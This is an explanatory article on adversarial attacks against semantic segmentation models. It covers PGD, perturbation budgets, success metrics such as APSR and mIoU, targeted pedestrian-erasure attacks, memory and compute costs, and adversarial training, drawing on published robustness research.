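# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation: why they are costly to compute and hard to evaluate

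## Semantic segmentation and adversarial perturbations

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. Automated driving, video surveillance and medical scan analysis rely on it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input image, computed to make the model's output wrong, and an adversarial attack is the procedure that computes it. The changed image often looks the same as the original to a person, but the model's segmentation of a street may omit the pedestrians or bear no relation to the actual scene.

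Research on adversarial attacks began with image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image. A segmentation model classifies each pixel, making up to two million predictions per image, and most of the difficulty of attacking one comes from that number. Computing an attack takes more memory and time. An attack can also succeed at some pixels and fail at others, so its measured strength depends on how successes are counted.

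### From image to segmentation map

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents a dataset of street images recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German. Each image is 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high, for a total of 2,097,152 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a segmentation model receives about 6.3 million numbers per image. Attack papers usually divide these numbers by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1.

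For each pixel, the model returns 19 raw scores, called logits, one per class in the Cityscapes benchmark. That makes nearly 40 million logits for this image. The model predicts the class with the highest logit at each pixel, and the grid of predictions is the segmentation map.

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to get such a map from a network built for classification. A classifier shrinks the image stage by stage, and its last layers discard position. Long and colleagues recast those last layers as convolutions, filters that slide across the image, so that the network produces a coarse grid of scores instead of a single set. Their converted AlexNet, an early image classifier, turns a 500 by 500 pixel image into a 10 by 10 grid. Further layers enlarge the grid to full resolution, and links from earlier layers, which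 still hold fine spatial detail, sharpen it. Every stage is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can calculate how a small change to any pixel value would affect a given logit, and attacks use this calculation.

The softmax function converts each pixel's logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. Developers train the model with the cross-entropy loss, which for one pixel is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Suppose a road pixel has logits of 6 for road, 4 for sidewalk and 1 for car, with the other classes too low to matter. Road gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a perturbation moves the road logit to 4.5 and the sidewalk logit to 5, the probability of road falls to 0.37, the loss rises to 0.99, and the predicted class changes to sidewalk. The loss for the whole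 image is the average over its pixels.

Two scores recur in everything that follows:

- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels to which the model gives the right class.
- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) takes, for each class, the correct pixels divided by all pixels that are predicted as or belong to that class, and averages the result over classes.

A lower value of either metric means a stronger attack. Papers differ in whether they compute mIoU over all images together or image by image, and this choice changes the result.

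### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change an image freely could fool any model, so researchers limit the perturbation. They usually bound its l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any colour value in the image. For a perturbation δ and a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the constraint is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

With a budget of 1/255, a red value of 120 can change to 119 or 121. With 8/255, it can change to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full scale. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. The norm measures only the largest change to any value, so an attack may change all 6.3 million values by the full 8.

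Some experiments use budgets smaller than a single 8-bit step (1/255). *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) goes down to 0.25/255. Saving the image in the ordinary 8-bit format would round away a change that small, so it exists only in the decimal numbers that the attacker feeds to the model.

### Projected gradient descent

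The attacker wants to maximise the number of wrong pixels, but that count doesn't show whether a small change helps. In the example above, lowering the road logit from 6 to 5.5 moves the pixel closer to an error, but the prediction is still road and the count doesn't change. Attackers therefore optimise an attack loss, which is a differentiable substitute for the count. Cross-entropy, which training already uses, works badly for segmentation because the attack can keep increasing it on pixels that are already wrong.

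Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to push the attack loss up within a budget. In the notation of Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, slightly simplified, one update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

where

- xₜ is the attacked image after t updates; x₀ is the original image or a random point within the budget around it;
- y is the map of true classes;
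- L is the attack loss, for instance the average cross-entropy;
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient, which holds one number per colour value and tells how fast the loss would rise if that value rose;
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so that every colour value moves by the same amount however small its gradient;
- α is the step size;
- Π is the projection, which clips each value back into the range from ε below to ε above the original, and into the valid colour range.

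An attack might start at the original image, where a pixel has a red value of 120, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. While the gradient stays positive, the first four updates raise the value to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth update in the same direction would give 130, which the projection cuts back to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image then turn this value's gradient negative, the next update lowers it to 126. The attack updates all 6.3 million values in parallel in this way. Each update needs one forward-backward pass, meaning one evaluation of the model and one gradient computation through it.

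The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing, since the attack increases the loss by descending on its negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR10, two datasets of thumbnail-sized images with one label each, so it does not establish that the same holds for segmentation, where one image can have two million labels.

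Mądry and colleagues also gave the standard account of defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images and then adjusts the model's weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly. Formally, the developer chooses weights to minimise the same loss that the attacker maximises by choosing the perturbation.

### Access, targets and origins

PGD as described is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. This is a strong assumption about a real adversary but a sensible one for testing, because a defence that works only while the model's weights are secret can fail if they leak.

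The update above is also untargeted, meaning that its goal is any wrong class at each pixel. The goal of a targeted attack is to make the model output a segmentation map chosen in advance, so it replaces y with that map and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This lowers the loss between the model's output and the chosen map.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported adversarial examples for image classifiers by 2014. Four papers extended the idea to segmentation in 2017, two of them by the same team from Bosch and the University of Freiburg. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) adapts an iterative targeted attack from classification to hide people. Its target map gives each person pixel the class of the nearest pixel that is not a person, and keeps the model's prediction everywhere else. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations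 Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) looks for one perturbation that works on many images. It builds its target maps from the model's own predictions, on the ground that an attacker does not know the true classes. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats both tasks as one problem with many targets per image. It proposes an algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), that at each step works only on the targets the model still classifies correctly. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) addresses the mismatch between the loss that attacks optimise and the measure used to evaluate them. Intersection over union is not differentiable, so the paper introduces an attack loss that tracks the evaluation measure and has a gradient.

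### Datasets and models

Most experiments use one of three datasets. Cityscapes has 5,000 images with fine labels, split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Annotators spent more than an hour and a half on each image. Cordts and colleagues defined 30 classes and dropped the rarest from the benchmark, which leaves 19. Where annotators could not tell what an image showed, they marked the pixels as void, and the evaluation skips those pixels.

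ADE20K covers a far wider range of scenes. A single expert labelled its roughly 25,000 images, and the benchmark keeps the 150 classes that fill the most pixels (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016, *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*). Ground-truth labels are not fully consistent. When the same annotator relabelled 61 of the ADE20K images six months later, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues compared two annotators on 30 images and found 96% agreement.

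Models also make errors without any attack, so an attack's damage can be judged only against the model's original score. The best PSPNet that Zhou and colleagues trained reached a pixel accuracy of 80.9% and an mIoU of 42.5% on ADE20K. The gap between the two scores comes largely from small and rare classes, which have little effect on pixel accuracy but count as much as any other class in mIoU.

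Five model families recur. Each builds on a backbone, a network that extracts features from the image. Developers usually train the backbone on classification first. Backbones are either convolutional networks or transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another.

| Name | Kind | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Dataset | Photographs with 20 object classes, such as person, dog and chair, plus background |
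| Cityscapes | Dataset | Street scenes of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, 19 evaluated classes |
| ADE20K | Dataset | Scenes of many kinds, 150 classes |
| PSPNet | Model | Pools features at several scales to take in the context of each pixel; often with a ResNet-50 backbone |
| DeepLab | Model | Uses "atrous" convolutions, whose filters have gaps and so cover a wider area; DeepLabV3+ is a later version |
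| UPerNet | Model | Merges features from several resolutions; recent attack papers pair it with the ConvNeXt-T backbone |
| Segmenter | Model | Uses a vision transformer, such as ViT-S, as its backbone |
| SegFormer | Model | Transformer-based; a common test case beside DeepLabV3+ |

### One prediction against two million

To fool an image classifier, an attacker has to change only one prediction. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) describes the search for the smallest perturbation that does this as an optimisation problem with one constraint. Segmentation adds a constraint for each pixel, which means more than 2 million for a full Cityscapes image. The ADE20K benchmark scales large images to 512 pixels on the shorter side, which still leaves at least 262,144 predictions to change.

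The number of pixels is a greater obstacle because the attacker cannot deal with them one at a time. In the segmentation network that Long and colleagues built on the VGG classifier, each output score depends on a window of the image 404 pixels across. The windows of neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely, so a change to the image that helps to flip one pixel's predicted class also alters the logits of thousands of pixels around it.

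Metzen and colleagues pointed out that the gradients for different pixels can conflict. The gradient for one pixel may point toward increasing a red value while the gradient for another points toward decreasing the same value, and the attacker can choose only one new value. PGD adds up the gradients of all pixels and takes the sign of the total, so a pixel with a large gradient can outweigh many with small ones.

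## What counts as a successful attack when every pixel has its own prediction

An attack on an image classifier either changes the predicted class or it doesn't. An attack on a segmentation model usually makes the predictions for some pixels wrong and leaves others right, so researchers have to decide how many predictions must change, at which pixels, and to what class. They use different definitions of success, and the same model can look fragile under one and robust under another.

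### Most damage or smallest change

The fixed-budget problem is to do the most damage with a perturbation of limited size. Croce and colleagues write it as

maximise over δ: Σᵢ L( f(x + δ)ᵢ, yᵢ ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f(x + δ)ᵢ holds the logits at pixel i of the attacked image, yᵢ is the true class of that pixel and L is the attack loss. PGD is an approximate way to solve it. Researchers then report the pixel accuracy or mIoU that remains at a budget of, say, 8/255. Most recent attacks, including the one by Matyasko and colleagues, use this formulation.

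The minimal-perturbation problem fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change that causes it. In the version of Rony and colleagues, it is

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖∞ subject to argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ,ᵢ ≠ yᵢ for i = 1, …, d

where k runs over the classes and d is the number of pixels. The constraint at each of the 2,097,152 pixels of a full Cityscapes image is that the class with the highest logit must not be the true class. The outcome is a perturbation size for each image, and a larger size means a more robust model. In both problems x + δ must also be a valid image.

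If an attack must make every pixel wrong, a few pixels can determine the size of the minimal perturbation. If a perturbation of 0.5/255 flips all but ten pixels, and those ten flip only at 20/255, the minimal perturbation is 20/255, although the segmentation was already useless at 0.5/255. Researchers therefore require only a fixed share of the pixels to be wrong, usually 99%.

The two formulations can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose a model makes no errors on clean images and faces two attacks, each with a budget of 8/255. Attack A makes 95% of the pixels wrong in every image. Attack B makes all pixels wrong in half of the images and none in the other half. Pixel accuracy falls to 5% under A and to 50% under B, so A looks much stronger. But if an attack succeeds only when at least 99% of an image's pixels are wrong, A never succeeds and B succeeds on half of the images.

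A fixed-budget attack can be converted into a minimal-perturbation attack, and vice versa. Rony and colleagues ran PGD inside a binary search, which tries 13 budgets and keeps the smallest at which 99% of the pixels are misclassified. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, clipped the perturbations from minimal-perturbation attacks to 8/255 and measured the remaining damage.

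### The attack pixel success rate

To say when an attack has done enough, Rony and colleagues define the attack pixel success rate (APSR), the share of labelled pixels in one image for which the attack reached its goal. For an untargeted attack,

APSR = Σᵢ mᵢ · [ argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ,ᵢ ≠ yᵢ ] / Σᵢ mᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if pixel i has a label and 0 if not, and the square brackets are 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. If an image has 2,000,000 labelled pixels and the model gets 1,985,000 of them wrong, the APSR is 99.25%.

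Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful if the APSR is at least 99%, though they acknowledge that any specific threshold is arbitrary. They argue that, from a security perspective, a model has failed if its segmentation is wrong almost everywhere, even if a few pixels are still correct. They add that a lower threshold might also be enough to ruin the segmentation, but their perturbations are tiny even at 99%, so the higher threshold is better evidence of their attack's strength. The DAG attack of Xie and colleagues provides a precedent. It was meant to run until it had fooled every targeted pixel, but on Cityscapes that rarely happens even after hundreds of steps, and the public code stops at 99%.

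In a fully labelled Cityscapes image, the remaining 1% is 20,971 pixels, enough for a pedestrian close to the car. Suppose the only pedestrian in the scene fills 20,000 pixels, or 0.95% of the image, and the model segments the clean image perfectly.

- If the attack makes every pixel wrong except the pedestrian's, the APSR is 99.05% and the attack counts as a success. The model still finds the one thing that the car must not hit.
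- If the attack makes only the pedestrian's pixels wrong, the APSR is 0.95% and the attack counts as a failure. Pixel accuracy is still above 99%, and the car may drive into someone.

Lowering the threshold enough to count the missing pedestrian as a successful attack would also count the model's ordinary mistakes as one. The DeepLabV3+ model that Rony and colleagues attacked has a pixel accuracy of 96.4% on clean Cityscapes images, so its APSR is about 3.6% before any attack.

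APSR gives every labelled pixel the same weight. Rony and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that mIoU is biased towards small regions and does not show how well an attack has solved the optimisation problem. Equal weighting makes APSR a reasonable way to compare attacks as optimisers, but a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting errors are.

The loss of the small object is probably the more realistic of the two pedestrian cases. Halmosi and colleagues show attacks on adversarially trained models that delete small birds completely from the predicted segmentation but leave part of a large bird.

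### What the attacker is trying to achieve

The easiest goal to state is to make the model predict any wrong class at each pixel. With 19 classes, any of the 18 wrong ones counts. The resulting segmentation can look absurd. Rony and colleagues show a Pascal VOC photograph in which a perturbation of 0.67/255 makes the model misclassify more than 99% of the pixels, and its output is a patchwork of television, person and chair. A system that checks its segmentations for plausibility could reject such a map.

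With a fixed target map t, the attack must make the model predict the specific class tᵢ at each pixel i, so the constraint becomes argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ,ᵢ = tᵢ. The APSR then counts the pixels predicted as their target class.

On Pascal VOC, Rony and colleagues target the background class for every pixel, so a successful attack leaves no objects in the segmentation. Halmosi and colleagues report that background already makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set, so an attack that turned every image entirely into background would make only about 26% of the pixels wrong on average. This attack would be perfect by the targeted measure but would fail on most images by the untargeted one. Croce and colleagues illustrate a similar attack on ADE20K, which tries to turn a whole image into "grass" or "sky" with a budget of 2/255. It completely changes a normally trained model's segmentation but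 hardly changes that of their adversarially trained model.

Cityscapes has no background class, so Rony and colleagues built a target from the training labels. They took the most common label at each pixel position across the training set. The resulting map looks like a typical street but has ragged edges, so they drew a smoothed version and used it as the target for every image. It contains road, sidewalk, car, building, vegetation, sky and an unlabeled area, but no people.

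Fischer and colleagues had the narrower goal of erasing one class, in their case people, filling the gap from its surroundings and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. They tested this on Cityscapes images scaled down to 1,024 by 512 pixels, with an early segmentation network that reached an intersection over union of 55.5%. With a budget of 10/255, the attack takes about a dozen steps of 1/255 each.

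One attack that hides people from a segmentation model was judged by the percentage of person pixels whose predicted class changed and the percentage of all other pixels whose predicted class stayed the same. With a perturbation budget of about 10/255, it changed the class of over 85% of the person pixels and preserved the class of over 97% of the others.

Both parts are necessary. If the attacker does nothing to the image in which the pedestrian fills 0.95% of the pixels, every pixel outside the pedestrian already has its target class, because the target there is the model's own prediction. The targeted APSR is then 99.05%, which would pass the 99% threshold. By Fischer and colleagues' measure, the attack fails because it hides 0% of the person pixels.

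An attack could meet both reported figures, for the share of pixels hidden and the share preserved, and still cause more than three times as many accidental changes as intended ones. If people fill 1% of a 1,024 by 512 image, hiding 85% of their pixels changes about 4,500 predictions, while altering 3% of the remaining predictions changes about 15,600.

Rony and colleagues considered erasure for their benchmark but decided against it because it isn't clear, in general, which class to erase. That is a fair objection for a benchmark, though a real attacker would presumably know which class they wanted to erase.

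Later work often keeps the split between pixels to change and pixels to leave alone. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) reports separate success rates for the two groups. *RePAIR* (2026) deals with backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead of computing a perturbation, but the same kinds of goals apply. The attacker tries to make the model label one class as another, such as car as road, which hides an obstacle, or road as car, which invents one. For the invented car, the success rate covers only the road pixels inside the region the attacker chose.

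Two further conventions can change a score without any change in the attack:

- **The reference.** Rony and colleagues compare the attacked output with the true labels, so pixels that the model got wrong from the start count as successes. *Indirect Local Attacks* compares it with the model's original prediction. Those pixels then count only if the attack changes them, and a change from a wrong class to the right one counts as a success.
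- **The direction of mIoU.** *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) scores targeted attacks by the mIoU between the model's output and the attacker's target map. A higher value then means a stronger attack, the opposite of the usual reading.

### How the goal changes the verdict

Rony and colleagues ran the same attacks with both kinds of goal. The table gives the median perturbation, in units of 1/255, each attack needed to reach an APSR of 99% on DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone. The target is all background on Pascal VOC and the smoothed majority map on Cityscapes. Failed attacks count as 255, so a median of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images. ALMA prox is Rony and colleagues' minimal-perturbation attack, which gives each pixel its own adjustable penalty.

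| Attack | Pascal VOC, untargeted | Pascal VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy (13 budgets × 40 steps) | 80.10 | 0.37 | 255.00 | 3.49 |
| PGD with a logit-difference loss (13 × 40) | 7.22 | 0.62 | 17.75 | 8.37 |
| DAG (larger step size) | 5.69 | 4.21 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

On Pascal VOC, PGD with cross-entropy needs a perturbation over 200 times larger for the untargeted goal than for the targeted one. Someone who ran only the untargeted attack would conclude that the model withstands clearly visible changes of almost a third of the colour scale, but the same attack with background as the target succeeds at 0.37/255.

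The dataset explains part of the difference. Most Pascal VOC pixels are already background, so the targeted attack only has to change the predictions on objects to background and preserve the rest. The untargeted attack has to make the model predict objects throughout the background. But this can't account for a factor of 200, since ALMA prox needs only a slightly larger perturbation for the untargeted goal (0.32 against 0.25).

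Cross-entropy loss concentrates an untargeted attack on pixels that are already misclassified, but a targeted attack on pixels that still need to change. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of the labelled class is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. In an untargeted attack, the labelled class is the true class, and the attack tries to lower p. A pixel that is already badly wrong, with p = 0.01, has a derivative of size 0.99, while a pixel that the model still gets right, with p = 0.99, has one of size 0.01. In a targeted attack, the labelled class is the target class, and the attack tries to raise p. The derivative is then small for pixels that have reached the target and large for those that are far from it.

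The second row of the table supports this. Rony and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, and kept the same number of budgets and steps. On Pascal VOC, the untargeted median fell from 80.10 to 7.22, while the targeted median rose from 0.37 to 0.62.

ALMA prox shows the opposite pattern on Cityscapes, where the targeted goal needs almost five times the perturbation of the untargeted one (1.15 against 0.24). Both goals cover the same number of pixels, so pixel count cannot explain the difference. The target map is probably harder to satisfy. At each pixel, any of 18 wrong classes satisfies the untargeted constraint, but only one class satisfies the targeted constraint. The target map is also the same for every image and, unlike the all-background target used for Pascal VOC, it contains edges of buildings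 and roads. The attack has to make the model predict those edges where the map has them, whatever the photograph shows.

The pattern also holds for models other than DeepLabV3+. On SegFormer, ALMA prox needs a perturbation of 0.33 for an untargeted attack on Cityscapes and 0.65 for a targeted one. On a DeepLabV3 model with adversarial training, it needs 0.81 and 3.64.

PGD with cross-entropy and ALMA prox give opposite results for which goal is harder on Cityscapes. I'd trust ALMA prox here because it finds smaller perturbations for both goals, and one attack's failure doesn't show that another would fail. Each successful result is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation needed, since a smaller one may exist.

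Even ALMA prox can fail on many images that another attack can solve. Croce and colleagues applied the 99% criterion to it and to their own fixed-budget attacks on 160 Pascal VOC images. The results were similar on a normally trained model, but on an adversarially trained model, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images at 32/255, while a PGD variant with fewer steps succeeded on all of them.

A change as small as 0.24/255 would be lost when the image is rounded to 8 bits. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces valid 8-bit images.

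### Unlabelled and background pixels

Some pixels have no true class. These include object boundaries in Pascal VOC and void regions in Cityscapes. Rony and colleagues exclude them from both the attack and the APSR. For an untargeted attack there is hardly an alternative, because a prediction can't be wrong if the pixel has no true class. For a targeted attack, excluding them is more of a convention, since one could still check whether an unlabelled pixel has reached its target class. The 2024 paper on patch attacks, in which the attacker covers part of the image, also excludes the pixels under the patch from its pixel accuracy.

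"Background" can be a correct prediction, but researchers often exclude background pixels from training and evaluation. Croce and colleagues argue that these pixels must count because assuming an attacker would change only non-background pixels is unrealistic, so a model has to be robust at every pixel, whatever its true class. For instance, an attack that makes a chair appear on an empty floor causes errors only on background pixels, and a score that excludes those pixels would not include any of those errors.

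Including background as a class barely affects a model's performance on the other classes. Croce and colleagues trained one ADE20K model on the usual 150 classes and another with background as a 151st class, and scored both on the original 150. Pixel accuracy was 80.4% for the first and 80.2% for the second, and mIoU was 43.8% for both. With adversarial training, pixel accuracy was 76.6% without the background class and 76.4% with it, and mIoU was 37.8% without it and 37.5% with it.

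Background pixels can dominate pixel accuracy. On Pascal VOC, a model that labelled every pixel as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74% without finding any objects. Halmosi and colleagues attacked a DeepLabV3 model that they had trained only on attacked images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its pixel accuracy was 46.16% with background included and 8.20% without it. They concluded that models like this one essentially learn to predict and protect the background.

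This is a reason to report the score on object pixels separately, as Halmosi and colleagues do. The attacker's background errors should still count, because Croce and colleagues' argument holds.

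## What an attack costs in memory and computing time

PGD needs one forward-backward pass per update, and a strong attack makes hundreds of updates to each image. The computing time for a whole evaluation is roughly

time = seconds per pass × passes per run × runs per image × images × models

A run is one complete execution of an attack. An image gets several runs if researchers try several attacks on it or start one attack from several random points. Unlike computing time, memory limits each pass. If a pass doesn't fit on the graphics processor (GPU), the attack can't run there, no matter how much time is available.

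### Memory for one gradient

Computing a gradient takes more memory than prediction alone because the computer must keep many of the layers' outputs, called activations, which it could otherwise discard once later layers had used them. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers to the image, multiplying by each layer's derivative. For many layers, that derivative depends on the layer's input during the forward pass. A ReLU layer, for instance, turns negative values into zero. In the backward pass, it lets the gradient through only where its input was positive, so the computer has to store where that was. By the end of the forward pass, the memory holds intermediate results from the entire network.

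These results are large in segmentation. An image classifier typically takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and a full Cityscapes image has 42 times as many pixels. Segmentation networks also keep finer grids than classifiers do, because they must locate object boundaries. HRNetV2 W48, a convolutional network, has a high-resolution branch that runs through almost the whole network and holds 48 values at each position of a 512 by 256 grid. One layer's output in that branch contains 6.3 million numbers, which take 24 MiB at four bytes each. The 19 logits per pixel take another 152 MiB at full resolution.

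Rony and colleagues reported in 2022 that computing the gradient of this model's logits for one full Cityscapes image takes about 22 GiB of memory, enough to hold more than 900 outputs of the size just described. They ran their experiments on A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory and left out every model that needed more, to make the comparison easier to repeat. This excluded DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone and the two largest SegFormers (B4 and B5).

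This limits what the results cover, since the largest models may behave differently. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes 76 segmentation models, found that SegFormer and InternImage with large backbones have some robustness to perturbations with a bounded l2 norm, which measures the total size of the change, but not to those with a bounded l-infinity norm. Larger GPUs have since made it possible to test such models. Most of the benchmark's runs fitted on one 40 GB GPU, but large versions of SegFormer and Mask2Former needed an 80 GB A100 or an H100.

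Promptable segmenters, such as SAM and its successor for video, SAM2, outline whatever object the user indicates, for example with a click. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) divides existing attacks on SAM into those that compute a new perturbation for every image, starting with one based on PGD, and those that compute one perturbation for many images. The same constraint applies to these attacks, since they have to backpropagate through a large image encoder, but figures for their memory use and run time are hard to find.

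### From one pass to a full evaluation

Rony and colleagues ran their minimal-perturbation attacks for 500 passes per image. With the largest model they kept, attacking the 500 validation images of Cityscapes took about 24 hours, or about 173 seconds per image and 0.35 seconds per pass. They say attacks on image classifiers take at most a few seconds per image.

The average time ALMA prox takes depends on the model and the image. These averages come from a shared computing cluster, so small differences between them mean little.

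| Model | Dataset | Seconds per image | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-50) | Pascal VOC | 28 | 0.06 |
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-50) | Cityscapes | 162 | 0.32 |
| HRNetV2 W48 | Cityscapes | 97 | 0.19 |
| SegFormer B0 | Cityscapes | 78 | 0.16 |
| SegFormer B3 | Cityscapes | 176 | 0.35 |

DeepLabV3+ takes almost six times as long on Cityscapes as on Pascal VOC because Cityscapes images have more pixels. A typical Pascal VOC photograph, scaled to 512 pixels on its shorter side, has about 350,000 pixels, a sixth as many as a Cityscapes image.

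The next table shows how long other attacks would take at the rate of 500 passes in 24 hours. These illustrative figures assume full-size Cityscapes images, one model on one GPU, and the same time for every pass.

| Attack | Passes per image | Time for 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 20 steps | 20 | 58 minutes |
| One run of 300 steps | 300 | 14 hours |
| 40-step PGD inside a 13-step binary search | 520 | 25 hours |
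| Three runs of 300 steps | 900 | 43 hours |
| Ten different attacks | up to 3,000 | 6 days |

The binary search has 13 steps. Each step runs the full 40-step attack at the midpoint of the remaining range of budgets, then discards half of that range. The search therefore takes 13 × 40 = 520 passes and narrows the range from the full colour scale to an interval of about 0.03/255.

The search is less thorough than it seems, because each budget gets only 40 of the 520 passes. If PGD fails at some budget after 40 steps but would have succeeded after 300, the search permanently discards all smaller budgets. If this happens at the first test, halfway up the colour scale, the final answer can't be lower than 127.5/255. This may have contributed to the very large perturbations that Rony and colleagues report for untargeted PGD with cross-entropy.

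Croce and colleagues evaluate models with the three runs of 300 steps. Halmosi and colleagues use the ten attacks, but they scaled Cityscapes images down to 1,024 by 512 pixels. This is a quarter of the full pixel count, which would cut the six days per model to about a day and a half. They tested 12 models on Cityscapes, so one GPU would need about 18 days, compared with 72 at full size. They say they explored few variants of the models mainly because of the "prohibitive cost" of a larger study.

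### Adversarial training

Ordinary training uses one forward-backward pass per image in each epoch, or round through the training set. Adversarial training with a k-step attack needs k passes to compute the perturbation and one more to adjust the weights, which Croce and colleagues describe as increasing computation by a factor of k + 1. With five steps, training takes about six times as long. Memory use hardly grows, because the computer can discard the activations after each step.

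Adversarial training may also need more epochs. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet model on Pascal VOC, starting from backbones trained either normally or adversarially on the ImageNet classification dataset. In the table, the number of passes is the number of epochs times (k + 1).

| Backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Passes per training image | Pixel accuracy at 4/255 | Pixel accuracy at 8/255 |
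|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 88.6% | 71.5% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 88.6% | 71.7% |

Fifty epochs of ordinary training would take 50 passes per image. Training the five-step model from an ordinary backbone took 36 times as many, or 1,800. Starting from the robust backbone gave about the same pixel accuracy with 300 passes. That count excludes the adversarial training of the backbone itself, which adds no computation only because researchers have already published such backbones.

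Attacking only half of the images in each training batch would lower the factor from k + 1 to k/2 + 1, or from 4 to 2.5 for a three-step attack. But models trained this way were much less robust when Halmosi and colleagues attacked them. Their pixel accuracy fell to 0.51% or less, while PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models trained only on attacked images kept between 39% and 70%.

### Savings that leave the result unchanged

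Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the others during the backward pass. In a network of 100 equally large layers, the computer might store every tenth output. During the backward pass it recomputes ten layers at a time, so it holds about 20 outputs at once instead of 100. This adds roughly one forward pass per gradient, which makes an attack take perhaps 50% longer. The gradient is the same apart from rounding, provided that any random operations repeat exactly. With this technique, a 40 GB GPU might have handled some of the models that Rony and colleagues excluded.

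Attack papers seldom discuss checkpointing. *AirflowAttack* (2026), which attacks models that combine images and language, mentions it only to explain that it was unnecessary because peak memory stayed below 22 GB. The attack ran five models at once on five GPUs. Running models or images in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't change the result or the total GPU time.

Checkpointing also weakens the argument that a defence is safe because attacking it takes a lot of memory. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) proposes protecting an image classifier by processing many slightly shifted copies of the input and combining their internal features. For one 224 by 224 pixel image, standard inference uses 346 MB of memory, while a gradient attack through all the copies uses 10,649 MB. The paper presents this increase as a defensive advantage,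 but 10.6 GB fits on a single modern GPU, and an attacker with less memory could recompute the activations of one copy at a time.

### Savings that weaken the attack

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so weakening it to save memory or computing time makes the model look more robust than it is, never less. An attack that uses little memory or computing time still proves that the model is vulnerable if it succeeds.

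*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reduces the number of passes by using only 20 steps per attack, because earlier work found this sufficient, especially for comparing models. Twenty steps are often plenty for models without adversarial training. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks of this length made almost all the benchmark's segmentation models fail completely.

Attacks on robust models need more steps. Croce and colleagues varied the number of steps in each of their three attack runs against an adversarially trained model. Going from 50 to 300 steps lowered the model's scores substantially, but going to 500 lowered them by only about another 0.1 percentage points. Matyasko and colleagues still used 300 steps in 2026, although some attack losses need fewer steps than cross-entropy to do the same damage.

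Short attacks can also make comparisons between models misleading, because they may overestimate some models' robustness more than others'. Suppose 20 steps lower model A's pixel accuracy to 30% and model B's to 40%, while 300 steps lower them to 28% and 5%. The short attack then wrongly ranks model B as more robust than model A.

A long attack seems to need only one run from a random starting point. When Croce and colleagues repeated their evaluation of a robust model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the pixel accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points.

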